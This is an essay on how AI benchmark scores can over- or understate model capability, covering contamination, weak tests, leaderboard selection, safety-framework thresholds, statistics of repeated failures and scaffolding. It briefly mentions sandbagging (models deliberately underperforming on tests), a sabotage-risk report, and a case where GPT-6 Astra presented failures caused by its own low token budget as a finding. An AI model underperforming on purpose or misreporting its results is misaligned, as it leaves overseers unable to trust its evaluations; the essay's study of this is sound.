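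A task that no model has tried has no estimated difficulty. Zhou and a larger group proposed a solution in 2025. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question requires, such as particular kinds of knowledge and reasoning, and used an AI model to rate the questions. They then profiled the abilities of 15 language models and used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. The predictions were better than those of several other methods, especially on benchmarks not used to develop them. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, and the method could still mislead if a model solves a problem in a way the ratings do not account for.

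A profile of a model's abilities can be more informative than a single number. For example, a hypothetical model might be at level 5 in mathematics and level 2 in reading images. It would probably fail a school geometry question printed as a diagram, which requires level 1 in mathematics and level 3 in reading images. But it may well solve a research problem written in plain text, which requires level 4 in mathematics and no image reading. An evaluator who gave it only the geometry question would learn something about how it handles images and almost nothing about its mathematics.

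## Can a benchmark score overstate what a model can do?

Small budgets, poor prompts and badly connected scaffolds all lower scores. But a model can pass a task without having the ability the benchmark's name suggests, much as some six-year-olds passed one of Binet and Simon's tests for age nine because someone had taught them the days of the week.

A benchmark score shows how many of the benchmark's items a model can get past the grader. To treat the score as a lower bound on programming or mathematical ability, we have to assume that the model passed by using that ability and that the items fairly represent it.

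The first assumption can be put as a sum. Let S be the share of tasks a model passed, a the share it passed without properly solving them, and r the share it solved but the grader rejected. The share it really solved is then

T = S − a + r

The score is too high when a is larger than r and too low when a is smaller, but evaluators rarely know either number.

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, because its tasks and their solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another model, GPT-5, had access to the solutions and questioned the three about each task for 15 turns, trying different prompts.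 For some tasks, all three reproduced the human programmers' fix or exact details of the problem. A separate check was meant to rule out cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much.

A model that can recite a fix when asked doesn't necessarily use it when solving the task. GPT-5.2 provides more direct evidence, having solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks needed a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had probably introduced this setting, and it added the setting.

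Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI does not report how many of the 31 solutions came from memory, so the comparison shows only that contamination could be large enough to matter. The company has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

Researchers can check for contamination by testing the model on something newer. Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game, and its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players also win more often there, so the rise does not mean Astra plays the new game better. But a model that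 had only memorised advice about the first game would probably have done badly at the second.

### Passing the tests with unfinished work

If a test tries a sorting program on only three lists, a model asked to write the program could cheat by having it store those three lists already sorted. It could also get the same score without cheating, by writing an incomplete program that happens to work on those lists.

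OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines how often weak tests could let an incomplete fix pass on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark the company had recommended. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 tasks broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Weak tests were the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' figure was 4.1 percent. These percentages measure how many tasks could let an incomplete fix pass, not how often models passed that way.

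The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second, so they probably don't explain all these passes. In many of the other broken tasks, the tests required details that the instructions left out. The model may have worked out those details from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them. OpenAI had also found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though it was rarer and milder. OpenAI has now withdrawn its recommendation.

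Weak tests are easy to miss because people usually check a set of tests by confirming that it fails on the faulty program and passes on the official fix. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, point out that tests can meet both conditions and still accept wrong fixes or reject right ones. They collected 82,579 attempted fixes for 619 tasks so others can check whether a set of tests separates good fixes from bad ones.

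### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a website that rates models by having people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version of the model is identical, because each score is partly luck. If luck moves scores up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher of two scores from identical versions will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

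Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that second gap may be a real difference in quality, and a company is entitled to release its better version, but publishing only the higher rating is misleading. The experiment with identical copies is convincing even though many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the site.

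Companies can also train their models on questions from the site's users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's further training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely resembles the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model did win more often, but the training brought limited benefits on other tasks, so the higher win rate was mostly not a sign of a generally better model.

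### Correct answers that fail

Faulty items can also make a score too low. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked at 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One task failed any program without a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned. Other tests checked for extra features, such as those for one task that covered three bugs when the description included only one.

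Those 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI had estimated. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3.

A test that rejects correct work can also favour a contaminated model. A capable model that has never seen the solution fails the `get_annotation` task, while a weaker one that remembers the name may pass. This fault adds to r for the capable model and to a for the weaker one, so the benchmark can rank the weaker model higher.

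Outsiders often can't tell how sound a benchmark is. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed in a batch of reviews in October 2026. Four more did not provide enough information for a verdict.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark may test something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem.

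They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each. For 46 randomly chosen papers, two experts answered independently. Their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

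The experts found that 78.2 percent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about two fifths of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 percent of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These figures describe what the articles contain, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued for it. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

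Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the ability, including what it leaves out.
- Keep other demands, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range the ability covers.
- State the weaknesses of any older dataset they reuse.
- Test for contamination and keep some tasks secret.
- Report uncertainty when comparing models.
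- Study the errors models make.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

Their example for the third recommendation is the AIME mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers. Its score would be a sound lower bound on its ability to solve AIME problems, but it could overstate the model's ability to do arithmetic in general.

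Bean and colleagues also apply their recommendations to GSM8K, which they consider a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time, since models do markedly worse on similar new questions. They are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

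METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

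METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. This was sensible, because 64.9 percent of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) said they initially trust AI-written changes less than human ones.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR treated a 68 percent acceptance rate as a full score. A model whose changes they accepted for 34 percent of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. With this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for how inconsistent their decisions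 are.

Maintainers rejected some of these changes because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Those are clearly false passes. Other changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A model that writes such changes can fix the bug, but that is only part of a programmer's job. Strictness about minor flaws does not explain the whole gap, because scores still fell by roughly half when METR counted as passing any change that the maintainers rated more than 80 percent of the way to acceptable.

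Estimates of how long a task models can handle also depend heavily on the standard for success. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses METR's figures for the length of task that models complete half the time. That length is 50 minutes if the work only has to pass the tests, and 8 minutes if a maintainer has to approve it.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompts and more elicitation would probably solve many of the problems. So the benchmark score overstated how useful the submitted work was, but the maintainers' verdicts may understate what the models could have produced with a chance to revise.

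Maintainers can also be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that AI agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower on the main task.

Newer models still do much worse when the standard includes the quality of the code. Snorkel AI (2026) runs Senior SWE-Bench, which gives credit only for solutions that are also "tasteful". In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first at 34.7 percent. Each solved 33 tasks, but the three had only 13 in common, and between them they solved 55 different tasks. The tasks differ from METR's, so these figures can't show whether the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code has narrowed.

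Epoch's tests of AI models on its own staff's work allow a similar comparison outside programming. In the October 2026 round, six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. The result slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch had dropped a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do.

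One of Astra's failures was a mistake about test conditions. Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

Software maintainers gave mixed accounts of AI contributions in late 2026. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80 percent of the changes submitted to SwiftTerm, and finds that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees a lot of "correct" code submitted to DataFusion that solves the wrong problem. Lamb suspects that most new contributors use short prompts and hardly check the results, so their submissions may fall well short of the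 models' best work.

### Correcting in both directions

A benchmark score can overstate what a model can do, but someone who has learned that small budgets lower scores may start to read every score as "at least this much". In an invented example, a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Six of these passes came from memory, and nine were incomplete fixes that got past weak tests. The 40 failures include eight correct solutions that the grader rejected and seven tasks the model would have solved with a larger budget.

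In this run, the model really solved 60 − 15 + 8 = 53 tasks, and it would have solved 60 with the larger budget. An evaluator who corrected only for the underestimates would add 8 and 7 to the original score and get 75, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60.

Elicitation can also produce more false passes. Suppose a model can't solve a task, but each wrong attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing a weak test. In twenty independent attempts, the model has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ chance of passing at least once, or about 64 percent. An evaluator who allows more attempts should read a sample of the new passes before counting them as evidence of ability.

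## Can any test show that a model cannot do something?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge whether it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. Much of the evidence consists of the model's failures on tests of the skills involved. Underestimating a model's mathematical ability usually does little harm, but a developer that underestimates its skill at attacking computer systems may release it without the safeguards it needs.

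### What developers do with a low score

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. It also defines some lower levels that the company tracks as well. If Google DeepMind finds that a model has reached none of these levels, it considers the risk acceptable for further development and release.

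OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning levels. If the model stays below those levels, a group of OpenAI leaders may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and "recommend no further action".

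In the European Union, a low score can also reduce how much testing a model gets. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause harm on a large scale. Following it is voluntary, but it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Under the code, independent outsiders must normally evaluate a model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify for this exemption, the model must score no higher than the older one on a set of quick benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no new way for the model to cause harm and know of no design difference that would make it riskier. These conditions make the exemption more reasonable, but a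 model that does badly on the quick benchmarks because of poor elicitation could still be exempted from the outside tests that might have revealed the mistake.

A developer can instead treat its own uncertainty as a reason to act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, waiting to move to more secure systems. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop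 ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The precautions turned out to be justified in Astra's case, but if the further tests had shown no danger, OpenAI would have delayed its research needlessly. Assuming the worst whenever a test is inconclusive can cause delays like this, so developers have a good reason to want negative findings they can trust.

### How hard evaluators have to try

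A low score is weak evidence that a model cannot do something if the evaluators tried less hard than an attacker would. OpenAI therefore tries to approximate everything an imagined adversary could get out of the model. It uses the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If it plans to release the model's parameters, it should also test what fine-tuning can achieve, because an attacker could then fine-tune the model.

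The European Commission's code similarly requires developers to match both the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users will have. It is more specific about resources, saying that evaluators need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering help to find software faults and refusals that lower the score. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

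Google DeepMind commits to testing models with "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power. It acknowledges that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than it does in its tests, and concludes that the tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. There, it may also judge a model by how much the model has sped up the company's own work.

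Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more exact. It called for 1 percent of computing power to go to elicitation and for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and a dangerous level of ability. The test result mattered because Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the right safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how much scores would rise with further progress. It explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as giving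 the model several attempts or having it write out its reasoning. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no fixed rule for elicitation or a buffer. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and publishes its evidence and reasoning every three to six months. This avoids a precise number that nobody can justify, but makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has tested too little.

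Some companies say even less about elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on it in seven companies' policies and provisions on accountability in twelve.

### How much room to leave

A safety margin is meant to cover abilities that the tests missed and any that the model may gain after testing. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. Moving it is reasonable if the original was a poor guess, but a margin gives little protection if the developer shrinks it whenever a model gets close.

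The European Commission's code requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail, without specifying its size. However, developers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold, which usefully limits the claim to a stated range.

OpenAI regards the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It says it accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments and repeats them when elicitation techniques improve. Its framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it, but it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra two weeks later.

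### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose that a model attempts one task 50 times and fails every time. If it has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If the model's true chance of success were higher than 5.8 percent, 50 straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the chance is lower than that, but it could still be 3 percent rather than zero.

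A 5.8 percent success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying, since by the formula for repeated attempts it would almost surely produce at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The table gives the limit for other numbers of failures, and the chance that a model exactly at the limit would succeed at least once in 100 new attempts.

| Failures without a success | 95% upper limit per attempt | At least one success in 100 new attempts, at that limit |
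|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

If an attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, a model at the upper limit will succeed at least once 95 percent of the time, as in the row for 100 failures. So a run of failures is reassuring only if the evaluator has tried much more often than an attacker would. At $10 an attempt, roughly what a long cyber run cost AISI, 3,000 attempts would cost $30,000 for a single task.

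Most evaluations have far fewer attempts per task. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation that eight developers reported with what the EU code asks for. One method it lists for tests on weapons of mass destruction is to make five attempts at a question. Five failures on one task put an upper limit of 45 percent on the model's chance of success per attempt. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a hundred extra attempts at each of ten unsolved mathematics problems. Even those attempts, on their own, were compatible with a 3 percent chance of success per attempt on any one problem.

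An evaluator might instead give the model one attempt at each of 50 different tasks. If the model fails them all, the 5.8 percent limit applies to its average success rate on tasks of that kind, not to its success rate on each task. A model that could always solve 5 percent of such tasks, and never the rest, would have about an 8 percent chance of failing all 50 tasks in a random sample. An attacker who needed only one of the tasks it can solve could still rely on it completely.

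The calculation also applies only to the conditions of those 50 attempts. If the token budget was too small for the task, a thousand more attempts at that budget would also have failed.

### When more attempts stop helping

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can do a task. If it can, it will succeed in 20 percent of attempts, unless a hidden fault in the setup makes every attempt fail. The chance of such a fault is 10 percent.

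After 50 failures, the probability that the model can do the task falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Another 5,000 failures would leave it at 9 percent, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the setup. If the model also fails in a second team's setup, which has its own independent 10 percent chance of a fault, the probability falls to about 1 percent. The drop is smaller if both teams use the same scaffold or have the same ideas about prompts, since they may then make the same mistake.

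Testing a model at several token budgets helps in a similar way. If the score rises with every increase, a failure at the largest budget is poor evidence of an upper limit. If the score levels off well before the largest budget, the failure is less likely to be due to a lack of tokens. AISI found no plateau in its simulated cyberattacks even at 100 million tokens, so failures in those tests could not rule out success with more tokens.

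Training the model on the task is a more demanding check, since it can bring out abilities that don't appear with prompting alone, as the experiments on hidden abilities showed. In 2025, before OpenAI released the parameters of its gpt-oss model, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two areas where a model's abilities could be dangerous. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag tasks. The trained versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas.

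This is much better evidence than a low score from the untrained model, because it covers something an attacker with the parameters could do. But an attacker might later find better training data or methods, and OpenAI could not take the parameters back. The conclusion also assumes that OpenAI's finding about o3, itself a negative one, was correct.

Models can also deliberately score low on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The European Commission's code requires developers to minimise this risk. OpenAI proposes using either an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

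### Testing the parts of a task

Failures on a whole task are more informative when the evaluator also tests its parts. Suppose an attack requires five steps and a model succeeds at each 40 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the model will complete the attack in about 1 percent of attempts (0.4⁵). An evaluator who tested only the whole attack, fifty times, would see no successes about 60 percent of the time and might conclude that the model is far from able to do it.

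Testing each step separately would correct that impression. It would also show how quickly success on the whole attack could rise, because a model that managed each of the five steps 80 percent of the time would complete the attack in about a third of attempts. Another model might succeed at four of the steps nearly every time and never at the fifth. Its failures on the whole attack would be stronger evidence that it cannot carry out the attack, as long as the fifth step is necessary and a human helper could not do it.

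AISI's simulated attacks record this kind of partial progress. In the 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8, and the best single run of any model at that point reached step 22. No model had finished, so they would all have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test, even though the step counts showed that they were getting closer.

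### Negative findings that did not last

In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests, some of which measured whether language models could exploit flaws in programs. The models did badly, and Meta judged that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt this kind of hacking. Two months later, Google's security team Project Zero tried some of the same tests, but gave the models a debugger, a tool for browsing code, a place to run programs, room to reason at length and several independent attempts. The top score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on another from 0.24 to 0.76. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, which had been available before Meta published its results.

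Project Zero's results showed that models of that generation could pass the tests, but the test programs were too small and isolated for the results to refute Meta's broader forecast about hacking. Project Zero itself thought models needed to improve substantially before they would be much use to working security researchers.

AISI's second simulated attack, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, shows how quickly a sound negative finding can go out of date. When AISI tested models released up to February 2026, the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. AISI described their performance as limited but did not claim that they could never do better. A few months later, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

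The earlier results may have been accurate for the earlier models. But the version that succeeded had the same name as one AISI had already tested, so the statement "Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete this attack" could have been true of the earlier version but not the later one.

Rapid progress makes it hard to choose a margin for such improvements. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. A developer planning for the next six months would have allowed for tasks about 1.7 times as long under the first estimate and 2.4 times as long under the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Anthropic was probably right that nobody could justify an exact buffer in 2024, but these figures are a reason to use a generous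 buffer rather than none.

Some developers are already finding it hard to argue that a model lacks an ability. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work and on the measures to prevent this. This kind of argument can succeed even if the model has the ability, but it instead needs evidence about how the model tends to behave and whether the safeguards work.

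### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a system is unable to do something, which no number of test runs can. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so a longer text adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

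In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can compute before it writes anything. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside it grows only slowly with the length of the text, and showed that circuits of a type called TC⁰ can compute anything such a transformer can compute in one pass. These circuits consist of simple gates, some of which check whether enough of their inputs are on, and the number of layers of gates stays the same however long the input is.

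One task is to give the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps, such as "swap the second and fourth cups". The obvious method is to follow the swaps one at a time, so longer lists take more steps. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve this problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no fixed-size transformer can do so in one pass either.

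The restriction largely disappears when the model writes out its steps. It can write down the order of the cups after each swap and read it back before working out the next one. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can solve problems like the cups one if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input. If that number can grow as any polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most of what people use computers for.

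These theorems seldom settle whether a particular model can do a particular task. The negative theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, but the input to a real task has a limited length. For example, a model could work through a list of 1,000 swaps in ten rounds instead of 1,000 sequential steps, by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs and then repeatedly combining the results in pairs. Ten rounds are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A network with dozens of layers might be able to do that in a single pass.

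The one-pass restriction also excludes much of what current models do, since they can write thousands of tokens of reasoning and run programs. The models that failed Apple's puzzles were writing out their reasoning, so the limit on a single pass cannot by itself explain why they failed.

The positive theorems prove only that some setting of a transformer's parameters would solve the problem. Training may never find that setting, so a model can fail at a task that a transformer could in theory do. And nobody has defined the abilities that worry governments most, such as planning an attack on a company's network, in mathematical terms precise enough to prove anything about them.

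Counting can sometimes give a firm upper limit on what a model can do. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, for example, the list of moves for thirteen disks is too long for the answer format and token limit. No future model could give it under those conditions either, but this limit is firm only because the conditions are so narrow.

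## Where does the comparison between children and models hold, and where does it fail?

Binet's caution about children's scores rests on the fact that children grow, remember the last test, work harder when someone is watching, and have parents who want a particular result. Only some of these facts have counterparts in language models.

### Crossing out letters

Psychologists of Binet's time measured attention by having a child cross out certain letters in a printed text and counting the letters crossed out. Binet and Simon found this count uninformative when the examiner sat beside the child. Pupils in a special class, who supposedly had very weak attention, crossed out as many letters as normal pupils.

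Binet then tried the exercise with Vaney, a Paris school director, on 17 pupils. Their teacher considered some of them attentive and the others inattentive. Each pupil crossed out the letters a, d, e, r and s for five minutes on three occasions. The examiner was present for the first two. For the third, the pupils sat together at a table and worked unsupervised. These averages come from the individual results that Binet and Simon printed, which have 18 rows although the text mentions 17 pupils:

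| Teacher's judgment | Letters crossed out, second sitting (watched) | Letters crossed out, third sitting (unwatched) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 148 | 113 |
| Inattentive | 109 | 61 |

When the examiner left, the inattentive pupils' scores fell by 44 percent and the attentive pupils' by 23 percent. Binet and Simon explained that an inattentive child does not dare to watch the flies on the ceiling while an adult is looking. They told the examiner that the letters the child crossed out "represent your action combined with his."

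Binet and Simon wrote that attentive children did as much work unsupervised as supervised, but their figures only partly support this. Four of the eight attentive children lost a quarter of their score or more when unsupervised, and two of those lost over half. The inattentive pupils were well behind even when the examiner was watching. The unsupervised sitting always came last, so boredom may explain some of the drop, as may the company of other children. Still, the examiner's presence probably raised the scores, and by more for some pupils than for others.

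### Encouragement and hints

Binet and Simon accepted this kind of help. They told examiners to praise every answer, right or wrong, with meaningless words such as "Splendid!", but never to teach, add an explanation or ask whether the child had understood. Binet had warned in 1905 that a beginner "talks too much" and guides the child toward the answer without noticing. He and Simon wanted new examiners to practise on about twenty children first, and complained that teachers who watched a session always wanted to help their own pupils.

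Binet and Simon did not always follow the rule themselves. When they asked one seven-year-old which of two boxes was heavier, he handed one over without comparing them, and they had to tell him to pick up both. They noted that even a child of four or five should not need this advice, but still passed him.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the early 1930s that help should be part of the test. In his example, two children both have a mental age of eight when they work alone. With leading questions and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other gets only to those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between a child's results with and without help the zone of proximal development. He thought it was a better guide to what the child was ready to learn than the unaided score.

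Later psychologists turned this idea into dynamic assessment. In one version, the examiner gives hints in a fixed order, from vague to nearly the whole solution, and records how many the child needs. A child who needs one hint and a child who needs six would both fail Binet's test.

Dynamic assessment, in which the examiner gives hints, can be compatible with Binet's advice. He worried about hints that nobody noticed or recorded, because they make it unclear what the score describes. An examiner can avoid that problem by fixing the hints in advance and counting the ones given.

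### Who gets the credit, the model or the scaffold?

A scaffold also helps with the work, and in 2026 ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, led to a dispute about which help should count. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, at first gave every model the same prompt and allowed no custom scaffolds on its official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system around it. This was reasonable, because Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade scaffold scored 97.1 percent on a game the scaffold was designed for and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", into which the organisation put as much human knowledge as it could, and which scored 95.3 percent on the public games.

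OpenAI objected that the official setup also withheld ordinary memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history of play. With them, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Neither setting contains any information about the games.

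ARC Prize now accepts two scaffolds on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. One carries forward notes the model selects, and the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI had proposed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the first and 99.9 percent with the second. Constantin (2026) reported the difference in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, a title that attributes the score entirely to the scaffold.

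That headline goes too far. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.6's official scores as 7.78 percent on the games ARC Prize keeps private and 13.33 percent on the public ones. Tripling the higher score would give only 40 percent. Astra had a similar kind of memory and scored 99.9 percent, so much of the difference must come from the model.

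Dividing the credit more exactly is often impossible. Suppose two models and two scaffolds give these scores:

| | Plain scaffold | Scaffold with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 30% |
| Newer model | 60% | 100% |

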